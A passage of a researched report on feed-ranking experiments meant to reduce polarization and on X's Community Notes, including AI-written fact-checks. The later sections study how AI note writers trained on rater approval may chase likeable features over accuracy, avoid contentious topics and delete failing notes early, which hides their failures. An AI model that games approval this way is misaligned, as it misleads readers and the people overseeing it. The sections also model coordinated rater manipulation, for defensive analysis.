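Across all five rankers, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations relative to the control group. This would move a typical participant from the middle of the control group to about its 49th percentile. The result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but would not be after a strict correction for the ten main outcomes the researchers had registered in advance.

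Participants rated their warmth towards each side on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. On average, they rated their own side about 40 degrees higher than the other. The rankers narrowed this gap by about 1.5 degrees, though this change was not significant at the 5% level on its own. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap in the United States has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year, so a 1.5-degree reduction would reverse roughly two and a half years of growth.

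About half of the reduction in the index seems to have come from participants feeling less warmly towards their own party, although neither half was statistically significant on its own. This matters for finding common ground because people who like their own party less are not necessarily more willing to deal with the other. More encouragingly, participants' trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

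The researchers detected no effect on empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, well-being or news knowledge. News knowledge is the outcome closest to the 2021 hope of better-informed decisions, and even Add News did not improve it. The researchers tested it rather crudely, by asking people to judge whether five recent headlines were true.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. This measure combined their answers about whether they had made meaningful connections, learned something useful, or seen things that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. The decline came mostly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing and that people may dislike having their assumptions contradicted.

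Stray and colleagues report that daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. These are changes of roughly 7–11%, since participants averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3 on X in the desktop browser. The researchers do not know why X differed. They conclude that a healthier feed does not have to conflict with a platform's business.

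The separate results make that conclusion less secure. In this table, an asterisk marks a change that was significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarization index (standard deviations) | Reported experience (standard deviations) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
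| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |

The five estimates for X average a rise of about 0.13 minutes, well below the pooled figure of 0.32. The pooled figures for time are almost identical to those for the two Jigsaw-based rankers alone, probably because the calculation compares people who share a start date and the researchers gave the control group the start date of those two rankers. The 0.32-minute rise therefore probably doesn't describe all five rankers. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by about a sixth, which a platform would notice.

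### What the pooled result can show

Only two of the five rankers, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", had individually significant effects on polarization. Stray and colleagues had planned in advance to pool the results from all five. Pooling gives a more precise estimate, because about 7,000 people had an altered feed but only about 1,400 had any particular one. It tests whether rankings like these reduce polarization on average, but it cannot show that each one does or that they work for the same reason.

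That limits what the experiment can show about bridging. "Add News" did not select posts for cross-party appeal, and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also demoted hostile posts. The two rankers that only promoted bridging posts, "Uprank Bridging" and "Diverse Approval", had the smallest estimated effects. Reducing hostility or adding reliable news may have produced most of the experiment's effect.

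But the experiment leaves open whether Diverse Approval worked. The 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from a reduction of about 0.046 standard deviations to an increase of about 0.024, so the ranker could be as effective as Add News or slightly harmful. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a summary by the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team, acknowledges that the experiment had too little statistical power to tell the rankers apart. Technical delays also meant that Diverse Approval reached X and Reddit only on October 5 and Facebook on October 21, about a month or more after the Jigsaw-based rankers. Its users therefore had a little over three months of altered feeds before the final survey.

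All five estimates pointed towards less polarization, which the team takes as a sign that various algorithms might work. However, the estimates are not independent, because every ranker was compared with the same control group. If that group had by chance become unusually polarized, all five rankers would look effective.

Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. The response rate was about the same for people with and without an altered feed, which makes serious bias less likely. The effect may also depend on X. When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the changes began, the estimated reduction fell to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant, although the smaller sample made the estimate less precise.

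### Would the effects be larger on a real platform?

Stray and colleagues give three reasons to expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking. They could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their social media reading, so participants still saw plenty of ordinary posts. Less polarized users also share less polarizing material, which would affect what their friends see. If constructive posts reached more people, politicians, journalists and other prominent users would have a reason to write them.

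The argument about phones is the strongest because it depends only on more exposure having a larger effect. The other two depend on how millions of people would react, which an experiment with scattered individuals cannot measure. Some reactions could reduce the benefit. For instance, users who find the new feed less rewarding may spend their time elsewhere.

How long an effect lasts may matter more than its size. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other methods of reducing polarization, mostly one-off exercises, narrowed the gap by an average of 5.4 degrees, more than three times their own result. But the review raised serious doubts about whether such gains last, and someone has to deliver each exercise to each person, whereas a platform can apply a new ranking to everyone indefinitely. The researchers think their experiment lasted long enough for users to adjust, since industry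 experience suggests this takes about three months.

### Removing hostility from X

The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, was shorter and narrower. It involved 1,256 X users in the United States, who used an extension for ten days in the summer of 2024. The first three days were a baseline, and the researchers altered some of the feeds for the other seven. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four counted as hostile.

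The extension pushed hostile posts far down some participants' feeds, reducing their exposure to those posts by 91% relative to a control group. These participants ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more hostile posts than their control group became 2.48 degrees colder. The fact that feelings moved in both directions, depending on the change to the feed, is good evidence that the posts themselves influenced them. Three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience, so probably few guessed the purpose and answered accordingly. The researchers found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes.

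Stray and colleagues describe the 2.1 degrees as similar to their own 1.5, but Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between the two parties. The 2024 participants were also heavier users, averaging 44 minutes a day on X, and they answered the final survey the day after the experiment ended. Some effects may have been brief, since participants with less hostile feeds reported less anger and sadness in surveys inside the feed but not in the final survey.

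The two experiments aren't entirely independent, since Martin Saveski and Michael Bernstein worked on both. Together, they provide stronger evidence for demoting hostile posts than for promoting posts with cross-party appeal.

### Why earlier experiments found nothing

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered feeds on Facebook and Instagram and found no effect on polarization. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. These users saw more content from sources on the other side and less uncivil language, but their affective polarization and seven other attitude measures did not change detectably. Another experiment replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. People used the platforms less, but their political attitudes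 stayed the same.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team thinks the most likely explanation is that Meta's experiments tested different changes. Showing people more posts from the other side differs from showing them posts from the other side that they might appreciate. This is plausible, but the fall in uncivil language on Facebook shows that a somewhat more civil feed is not always enough. Political news was also a small fraction of what Facebook users saw, whereas about a third of the posts in the 2024 experiment on X concerned politics or social issues. An effect as small as 0.027 standard deviations would also be easy to miss.

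In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation: switching off an algorithm may not undo its earlier effects. In 2023 they assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Neither switch changed affective polarization. But people who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events, while those who moved the other way did not change. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

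A feed can therefore change what people think about policy without changing how they feel about the other party. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did not include policy opinions among its main outcomes, so a ranker could have shifted those opinions in one direction unnoticed. An institution that relied on public opinion would need to know about such a shift, even if hostility also fell.

In their Bluesky experiment around the 2024 election, Brady's team also tested a feed that gave less prominence to extremely frequent posters and toxic posts, and more to constructive dialogue. Northwestern University reports that people with this feed saw less toxic and outraged content than people with the engagement-based feed, judged more accurately how acceptable others found toxic posts, and enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. The engagement-based feed made people think their network was more hostile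 to the other party, but did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not carry over to a more divided platform.

Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building open-source feeds for Bluesky and related apps. People who choose these feeds may already be less hostile than average, so the team will still need random assignment to measure their effect.

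## Records of a deployed system: AI-written fact-checks on X

The experiments on feeds lasted weeks or months and involved a few thousand people, whereas Community Notes has run since 2021. X releases the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so outside researchers can study a bridging system in full-scale use. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2025 contributors had written nearly 1.8 million notes and rated them almost 150 million times. These records show what raters approved of, but they are a poorer guide to whether the notes were true, which became a more pressing question when AI systems began to write them.

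### Notes before AI writers

A published note appears to slow the spread of a misleading post. Miller and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Slaughter and colleagues, which found that reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note, and an earlier study by Yuwei Chuai's team, which put the average reduction in spread at 62%. Chuai's team also found that a note roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. Truong and colleagues caution that researchers agree less about the effect early in a post's spread, or when the post comes from an influential user.

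The 46% reduction applies only to reposts made after the note appears. If a false post would get 1,000 reposts without a note, and 800 of them happen before the note appears, the note prevents 46% of the remaining 200. That is 92 reposts, or about 9% of the total.

Most notes never appear. Truong and colleagues cite a study covering January 2021 to January 2025, in which 8.3% of notes reached Helpful status, after an average of 26 hours. A minority of very slow notes raises that average. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a mean of 21.7 hours between writing and Helpful status, but a median of 6.2. It also takes time for someone to write a note. For posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before the first note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. Of the health notes, 87.9% never got enough ratings for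 a verdict.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of the 43,782 notes X displayed between November 2022 and July 2024 later disappeared. Some of these reversals may have corrected mistakes, and others may have come from a late wave of ratings by one political camp, but the counts alone don't show how many were of each kind.

### Professional fact-checkers and other platforms

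Some volunteers cite professional fact-checkers in their notes. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, used language models to label the sources in a large collection of notes. They found that at least 5% of English-language notes, and 7% of the published ones, linked to a professional fact-check, according to a summary by Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025) in *Community Notes*. Stewart and colleagues also cite a report by the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es, which found that X published 12% of notes that cited professional fact-checkers, compared with 8.3% of all notes.

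Stewart and colleagues consider the overall reliance minimal because so few notes contain such links. But counting links may understate it, since a volunteer can read a fact-check and then cite the document it mentions. The higher publication rate could also arise because professionals tend to choose claims that clear evidence can settle, and notes on those claims might have been published more often anyway.

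If notes depend on professional fact-checking, a platform that replaces its fact-checkers with notes may weaken the notes too. Stewart and colleagues report that Meta was one of the two largest sources of income for fact-checking organizations in 2024, and that only 26.7% of the organizations in the main international network received no money from it. After Meta announced that it would end its US programme, 30% of fact-checking organizations expected to reduce their output.

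Meta runs its own version of Community Notes in the United States. In September 2026 it began testing the system in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries, as a step towards replacing its fact-checking programme there, but gave no date for doing so. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation, does not consider notes an adequate replacement. TikTok has a similar feature called Footnotes, which had more than 80,000 contributors by July 2025. Truong and colleagues report that both companies adopted X's core algorithm but give researchers no access to their data, so nearly all the evidence comes from X.

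Professional fact-checkers who took part in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) thought that community notes could cover more claims than professionals can, but complained of uneven quality, possible bias and slow publication.

### How AI writers gain entry

AI writers could plausibly help with the shortage of notes and the delay in writing them. X lets members of the public operate one if they have a verified email address and phone number and use an account that isn't already a Community Notes contributor. Miller and colleagues describe the entry test, which examines the writer's 50 most recent trial notes:

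- At least 95% must contain working links.
- A classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse.
- At least 30% must score above the bottom fifth of published notes on a model called ClaimOpinion, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

ClaimOpinion is a small language model that X trained on past ratings. It predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding an opinion. None of the three checks tests whether the note is true. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started the process and 32 of them had submitted notes for rating.

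X then limits how many notes each AI writer can submit, according to its "hit rate". To calculate this, X subtracts the number of notes that raters judged not helpful from the number that reached Helpful status, then divides the result by the total number of the writer's recent notes. Notes with fewer than ten ratings and no verdict do not count. Suppose a writer submits 100 notes, of which 22 reach Helpful status and two are judged not helpful. The hit rate is 20%, which allows the maximum of 500 notes a day. If only 12 reached Helpful status, the hit rate would be 10% and the limit would be 50 notes a day.

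This is a demanding standard, and people face no such quota. Among comparable notes by people, 10.4% reach Helpful status and 9.0% get a "not helpful" verdict, so the average human hit rate, the difference between the two, is 1.4%.

X also controls which posts an AI writer sees. The smallest feed has about 428 posts a day, each with note requests from several users. The largest has about 24,400 a day and includes posts where a single user has, for example, asked Grok whether the claim is true. An AI writer must build a record of success before it can use the larger feeds. What AI writers check therefore depends heavily on what users flag, and users concentrate their requests on a small share of posts. In Chuai and colleagues' data, which predate AI writers, 6.3% of the requested posts attracted more than half of all requests.

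Contributors' ratings decide whether X publishes an AI-written note, just as they do for a human-written one. However, the rating form identifies AI-written notes as AI-generated.

### AI and human notes on the same posts

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI note writer from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched the web and X for evidence. A second model, GPT-5-mini, then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. It declined to write notes on 29% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and on another 7% for lack of evidence. The system did not receive other people's notes on the same post.

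The AI system submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on posts in the same set, though only 814 posts received both an AI note and a human one. 42,521 contributors rated these notes 108,169 times.

Centrist raters gave AI notes scores about ten percentage points higher than human notes, which they already rated well (about 78.5%). The advantage was nearly as large among raters on the left, at 9.5 points, but only about 1.2 points among those on the right. Li and Bakker also fitted a curve to the ratings. For a rater at position *f* on the line of disagreement, where negative numbers are on the left, the estimated advantage of AI notes is:

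0.104 − 0.087*f* − 0.190*f*²

This comes to 0.10 at −0.5 and 0.01 at +0.5. Beyond about +0.55 it is negative, so the most right-leaning raters slightly preferred notes by people. Estimates near the ends of such a curve are less reliable, but they are a reason to qualify the paper's conclusion that AI notes did better "across the political spectrum".

Despite their higher ratings, only 13% of the AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. The AI writer could not see a post until enough users had flagged it, while people could write notes at any time. On posts with both types of note, people had written 66% of their notes before the AI note arrived. Earlier notes are displayed for longer and more prominently, so the median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note only 22.

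They point out that the algorithm penalizes notes with few ratings, but in the simplified formula that penalty lowers a score by less than 1% at 22 ratings. Miller and colleagues report that a note effectively needs about ten ratings to be published. A bigger obstacle is probably that late notes are more likely to fall short of this minimum.

Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only "common raters", the people who had rated every note on a post, so that the same people judged all the notes being compared. If 40 people rated just the human note and three rated both, the analysis kept only those three. The restriction left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes.

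The AI notes still scored modestly higher, averaging 0.21 against 0.18 for the human notes. Raters who judged both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time. They preferred the AI note in 15.8% of cases and the human note in 13.2%. The method does not remove every effect of timing, because someone who has learned the facts from the first note may find the second less useful.

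Raters could also tick reasons for their verdicts. They marked AI notes as having good sources more often than human notes (58% against 51%) and as argumentative or biased less often (15% against 22%). But they were more likely to call AI notes unnecessary (37% against 26%), often because the AI had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim.

Data from the whole platform seem to favour AI writers much more. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the US think tank R Street, examined 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that 18.0% of AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human ones. However, it did not compare AI and human notes on the same posts. People can write about any post, including those hardly anyone sees, while AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged. In Li and Bakker's sample, which contained only flagged posts, the human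 success rate was also 18%. Much of the AI advantage on the whole platform may therefore come from the choice of posts.

### X's own Community Writer

The number of published AI notes grew quickly. In November 2025, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* reported that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible to the public each day. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of publicly visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

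The largest AI writer, Community Writer, belongs to the operator of Community Notes. Miller and colleagues, who describe it in a September 2026 paper, all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they were evaluating their own product. They have released its code, and they say Community Writer has the same access and quotas as other people's AI writers.

The Community Writer first uses a model to predict which posts are likely to end up with a published note, based on each post's content, its author's history and people's reactions to it. Two versions of Grok then research the chosen posts. For each post, each version drafts up to three notes or declines to write one. The system then uses ClaimOpinion to pick the best draft from each version. Further models reject drafts that raters would probably not find helpful, that resemble recent failures, or whose sources do not match the images in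 the post.

After submission, another model checks the note's ratings every minute and may delete the note after as few as three ratings if it seems likely to fail. The system may propose a revised version one hour after submission and again at three hours.

Few posts end up with a published note. From June 2 to June 29, 2026, the largest feed contained 682,889 posts. The first model kept 116,649 of them, and the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787, submitted notes for 8,981 and had notes published on 946.

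Across all the feeds, the Community Writer produced 41% of all notes proposed on X that month and 52% of those that reached Helpful status, but received only 22% of the ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it also means that fewer people check each note. On average, its proposed notes each received about 40% as many ratings as other proposed notes, partly because the system deletes its unsuccessful notes so early.

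Those deletions make it harder for outsiders to judge AI writers. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) points out that X removes deleted notes from its public data. A researcher who downloads that data may therefore see an AI writer's successes but not the failures it withdrew. Miller and colleagues do count deleted notes in their comparison, as "low quality" outcomes.

They argue that AI writing adds to human work instead of displacing it. Among posts with a published note, 42% had only AI-proposed notes and 30% had only human-proposed ones. They interpret the 42% as cases where people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another, but some contributors may never have seen those posts.

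The number of published notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, so AI writers have increased coverage. Yet if the Community Writer's share was still 52% at the end of that period, everyone else combined was publishing about 11% fewer notes than all writers had a year earlier (1.86 × 0.48 is about 0.89). This is only a rough check because the 86% and 52% figures come from different months. R Street found that the number of notes people wrote was fairly stable up to March 2026, but fewer of those notes could be published if AI notes arrive first or take up raters' attention.

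Volunteer raters' attention is now the main constraint. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of submitted notes rose 59% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell 35%. Together, these figures imply that the total number of ratings rose only about 3%.

### Merging and revising notes

A language model can also combine several human-written notes on a post into one, as in Supernotes, a method that De and colleagues published in 2025. The combined note is meant to win support from a wider range of raters. For example, one existing note may have a better source, while another has more neutral wording. De and colleagues tested the method with recruited participants rather than on X, so it is untested against the problems of timing and scarce ratings that affected Li and Bakker's notes.

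In X's Collaborative Notes, a contributor with a good record flags a post, Grok drafts a note, and contributors suggest changes. If raters dislike the draft, the system writes a new version, and it may keep revising until the note has gone two weeks without a change. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* covers all 19,146 versions that X had produced by May 5, 2026, on 10,600 posts.

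De, Slaughter and colleagues sorted the contributors' suggestions by type. About 40% disputed a claim, 21% were about whether the post needed a note, and 16% asked for more context. Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing verifiable. Grok adopted 38% of the suggestions that criticized a source, but only 1% of those that expressed a value judgment. It also seldom acted on complaints about the use of AI, which made up 5% of all suggestions.

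Later versions scored better than first drafts. Some of this improvement would probably have happened without useful feedback. The system is more likely to replace a version that raters dislike, and unusually bad ratings are often partly due to chance, so the next version will tend to score higher even if it is no better. But notes with long revision histories improved more than those with short ones, and suggestions that challenged the main claim preceded larger gains than most other types, which suggests that the feedback helped.

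Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of notes written by people alone over the same period. The most likely reason is a lack of ratings. A note needs about ten ratings to be published, but half of the collaborative notes had five or fewer raters, even counting everyone who rated any version. Revised notes also lose raters, since only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second.

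The people who did take part were more politically polarized than other raters and had rated far more notes. Asking more of volunteers seems to have made them fewer and less representative, and both are serious problems for a system that depends on agreement between different kinds of people. But 76.5% of the posts with collaborative notes had no other notes, so the feature reached posts that other writers had missed.

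### What a writer learns from approval

Rater approval shapes almost every stage of the Community Writer. SpaceXAI trained one of its two Grok models on data about which notes people had previously found helpful, and trained other models to predict whether a note would reach Helpful status. X's quotas give all AI writers a similar incentive. Raters don't always recognize the truth, and they also respond to a confident tone, a familiar news source and a conclusion that suits both sides. A system that learns from their approval may therefore become better at writing notes with these features than at getting the facts right.

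Miller and colleagues measure approval, speed and the use of ratings, but not accuracy. Some features of their system should favour accurate notes. The models search for evidence and can skip a post if they do not find enough, and one check compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited sources. Raters also penalize missing sources. Approval has coincided with accuracy in the past. In a 2024 study that Miller and colleagues cite, Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. However, that study was done before any AI writer had learned from the ratings, and it covered a subject with plenty of authoritative sources.

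Li and Bakker's tag data hint that notes can be better liked without being more accurate. Raters who found fault with an AI note ticked "incorrect" 24.0% of the time, compared with 22.6% for human notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters liked the AI notes more and thought them better sourced and more neutral, but did not find them less prone to error. The tags record raters' opinions, and some people probably tick "incorrect" because they dislike a note's conclusion.

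Li and Bakker also found that AI notes cited somewhat more reliable websites than human notes did, among websites with independent ratings. Reuters was cited in 7.7% of AI notes and 1.6% of human notes, which relied far more on posts on X. A reliable source makes an accurate note more likely, but the note can still misreport the source.

The most direct outside evidence comes from the journalist C.J. Robinson of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, who, writing for CJR, found many AI notes that were wrong or lacked crucial context. One dated an incident to September 2025, "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", and another called the sitting president a private citizen. Raters kept both notes off the posts. Robinson also concluded that AI notes were not obviously better or worse than human ones, but did not give an error rate. The systems have also changed a lot since November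 2025.

Seeking raters' approval may do more damage through the notes that writers avoid than through those they publish. Renée DiResta, who has studied rumours over several US election cycles, built an AI writer to correct false claims about the 2026 midterms. She reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that raters often rejected well-supported notes on partisan subjects. To keep up its success rate, the bot began to write about health as well. Its notes on harmless topics such as the causes of body odour did well, but those explaining that COVID vaccines are safe, or that ivermectin does not cure cancer, got a very hostile reception. A writer that learned only from these results would stop writing about vaccines and choose harmless topics instead, even if all its notes were accurate.

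A rumour in June 2026 claimed that officials had rigged the Los Angeles mayoral count against one candidate, on the grounds that one update had given him no votes. The evidence against it was unusually clear. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) that the local US Attorney reviewed the official records and said every candidate had received votes in every update. People and AI systems both submitted notes, but none passed the rating process.

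In October 2026, just before the midterms, The Straits Times reported that the watchdog NewsGuard had collected posts on X that made false claims about the elections and found that 93.1% still had no note. AI systems had by then been writing notes for more than a year. The figure does not describe X as a whole, because NewsGuard looked only at election claims, on which agreement is especially hard to reach. But voters and election officials particularly need accurate information about these claims.

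R Street found more encouraging results for notes about politics: 15.8% of those written by AI reached Helpful status, compared with 5.7% of those written by people. The comparison again does not compare notes on the same posts, but it suggests that AI writers still write about politics and may be better than most people at wording a correction that both sides will accept.

### The raters' final say

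X replies to these worries that contributors, not the platform or an AI, decide which notes everyone sees. An AI writer can propose a false note but cannot publish it. The cases Robinson found support this reply, since the raters blocked the bad notes. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on X shows that people value them.

Even an unpublished draft can do harm, though. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note that wrongly dated an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston to 2017. X never displayed the note publicly, but contributors could see it. According to CJR, screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted. The AI writer eventually corrected itself.

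The raters' veto is also a weaker safeguard against a writer that has learned from their past decisions. Suppose raters rarely open the cited sources and tend to trust a note that links to Reuters. A writer trained on their ratings will learn to link to Reuters, and those raters are unlikely to notice when the article doesn't support the note. People who write notes can exploit such habits too, but they don't usually learn from millions of ratings or submit hundreds of notes a day. Adding more raters would not help if they had the same habits.

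Raters can also judge only the notes they are shown. The Community Writer's models select which posts to attempt and which drafts to discard, and they may withdraw a note after three ratings. People can still write notes on posts the system skips, and the 30% of noted posts without any AI proposal show that they do. But one operator's system writes over half of the published notes, so a systematic error in its choice of subjects or sources would affect far more readers than any volunteer's bias could. R Street, which is generally enthusiastic about AI writers, also warns of this risk.

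Independent fact-checkers could test the accuracy of AI notes with fairly little work by taking a random sample of published AI and human notes on the same posts, removing any sign of who wrote them, and checking each claim against its source. Repeating this every few months would show whether accuracy was keeping up with raters' approval as the AI writers learned. Checking a sample of the rejected and deleted notes would show how many accurate corrections the raters, or the AI writer's own filters, had kept from readers.

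## Simulations and persuasion studies: how the tools could be manipulated

X's records show how people rated a note but not why. A contributor who marks an accurate note "not helpful" may have misread it, disliked its tone or wanted to hide a correction. Some researchers have therefore used simulations, where they decide in advance which notes are good and which raters are dishonest. Participants could also manipulate an AI-mediated discussion by exaggerating their views or inventing extra participants, and whoever runs the AI could bias what it writes. There is less direct evidence about these risks, and some of it comes from experiments on political persuasion.

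### Errors with honest raters

Truong and colleagues ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings. They set each note's true helpfulness and slant, and each rater's true leniency and viewpoint, so they could compare the algorithm's decisions with the correct ones. They defined the suppression rate as the share of helpful notes that the algorithm fails to publish, and the pollution rate as the share of published notes that are unhelpful.

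In an easy test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, suppression was 1.3% and pollution 7%. The algorithm did far worse when the simulation copied the sparse ratings on X, with 10,750 raters each rating an average of about 170 of 20,000 notes. Even though every rater was honest, suppression stayed above 40% in these scenarios and passed 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. Pollution reached almost 80% when the notes were highly polarized. The paper's discussion gives lower figures for the most favourable scenario, 30–40% for both rates.

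The pollution rate can be high even when the algorithm rejects most unhelpful notes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes are helpful, and the algorithm publishes 110 of those and 80 of the other 800. It has rejected 90% of the unhelpful notes, but 42% of the published notes are unhelpful. "Unhelpful" also includes notes that only just miss the standard. In the favourable scenario, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have been published, so many errors must have been near misses.

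### Raters who mark down good notes

Truong and colleagues then added "bad raters", who rated poor notes honestly but reversed their judgment of any note good enough to publish. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, even without coordinating, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes.

Such a small minority could do this partly because a note's score falls by about 0.12 if 12% of its raters switch from "helpful" (1) to "not helpful" (0) and nothing else changes. That takes a note from 0.50 to 0.38, below the threshold of 0.40. Since no rating can exceed 1, even excellent notes have little margin above the threshold.

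X tries to prevent this with a filter that excludes raters who disagree too often with the algorithm's provisional labels. When bad raters are rare, most labels are right and the filter catches the bad raters. Once they make up about 12% of raters, they change the labels, so their ratings look accurate. Truong and colleagues attribute the breakdown to this failure. But the results were much the same when they switched the filter off, which suggests that it had offered little protection to begin with. A better filter might help, but restoring the current one would not be enough.

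In another set of simulations, coordinated bad raters marked down only the helpful notes that leaned one way. When they made up about 20% of all raters, they suppressed every helpful note on that side, and the share of that side's notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20% to 1%. The other side's notes were unaffected. If raters were also polarized, or tended to rate notes from only one side, bad raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes while making up as little as 5% of all raters. The researchers think this kind of attack would be easier to detect than a general breakdown, because the number of published notes from one side would fall.

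These thresholds depend on the simulation's assumptions. It assumed that bad raters could recognize helpful notes about as well as honest raters, and it spread them across all notes. The researchers chose settings that reproduced the mix of ratings on X, but other settings would have reproduced it too. They also judged notes by the two basic thresholds, while X uses additional models. The data they took from X in June 2025 included about 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be roughly 138,000 people, far more than most campaigns could recruit. But real campaigners could concentrate on a few notes. Six people are 12% of the raters on a note with 50 ratings, and if they rated honestly elsewhere, the filter would have no basis for excluding them.

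### Evidence from real ratings

About 20% of Community Notes raters give 80% of the ratings. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) reran X's code on the ratings up to December 2025, leaving out the most active raters. Without the top ten, 4,587 of the 152,565 notes with Helpful status (3%) lost it. When they removed the top 10,000, about 0.8% of the 1.3 million raters, only 69% of the notes labelled "not helpful" before or after the change had that label both times.

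The most active tenth of raters were also more politically polarized, judging by whose posts they defended. They may simply be conscientious volunteers, so this doesn't show manipulation. Removing the same number of ratings at random would also have changed some results. Still, the findings suggest that someone who wanted to influence X's notes might need the help of dozens of very active raters rather than thousands of occasional ones.

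Contributors also seem to rate notes along partisan lines after X publishes them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, the study of displayed notes that later disappeared, found that ratings surged once a note became visible. Contributors who usually agreed with the note's author gave it more support, while those who usually disagreed marked it down, and their reaction seems to have contributed substantially to the disappearances. Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about health or politics and from posts by influential users. An organized campaign could produce this pattern, but so could thousands of annoyed individuals acting separately, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which happened.

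### Possible repairs

Goyal and colleagues tested whether their proposed algorithm, which gives more weight to raters who track the quality of notes, would resist manipulation. They took real ratings and corrupted those of between 1,000 and 100,000 of the 172,780 most active raters, so that a third of the corrupted raters voted by political side, a third voted at random and a third always voted "helpful". In about 96% of random pairings of an honest rater with a corrupted one, the algorithm gave the honest rater more weight, even when more than half of the active raters were corrupted.

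Those attackers were careless, however. In a harder test, the researchers formed 100 groups of established raters, and each group marked down good notes from the other political side. Compared with the standard algorithm, the new one reduced the damage to the notes' scores by only 8% with ten raters in each group, 39% with 40, and 31% with 80. Most of the damage remained because these raters had already earned good reputations. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that people could rate honestly for a while and then use their reputation against a few targets, and that a large enough group could shift the scores the algorithm uses to judge raters. They suggest giving recent behaviour more weight.

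Truong and colleagues suggest encouraging people to rate notes from all sides, since one-sided rating made the system easier to break. They add that a sudden fall in one side's published notes could signal an attack, but X would need an independent way to classify the notes by slant, because its algorithm's own estimates become less accurate during an attack. Nudo and colleagues propose limiting how much any one rater can contribute.

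### Participants who exaggerate

If a system adds up strengths of preference, a participant can gain influence by exaggerating, which leaves honest participants with less. In the earlier example, one furious opponent of closing the high street changed the winner. Tessler and colleagues give this as a reason to use rankings, which record only the order of each person's preferences. But voters can sometimes gain by ranking dishonestly too. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this is true of every ranking rule that always picks a single winner from three or more possible winners, unless one person dictates the result.

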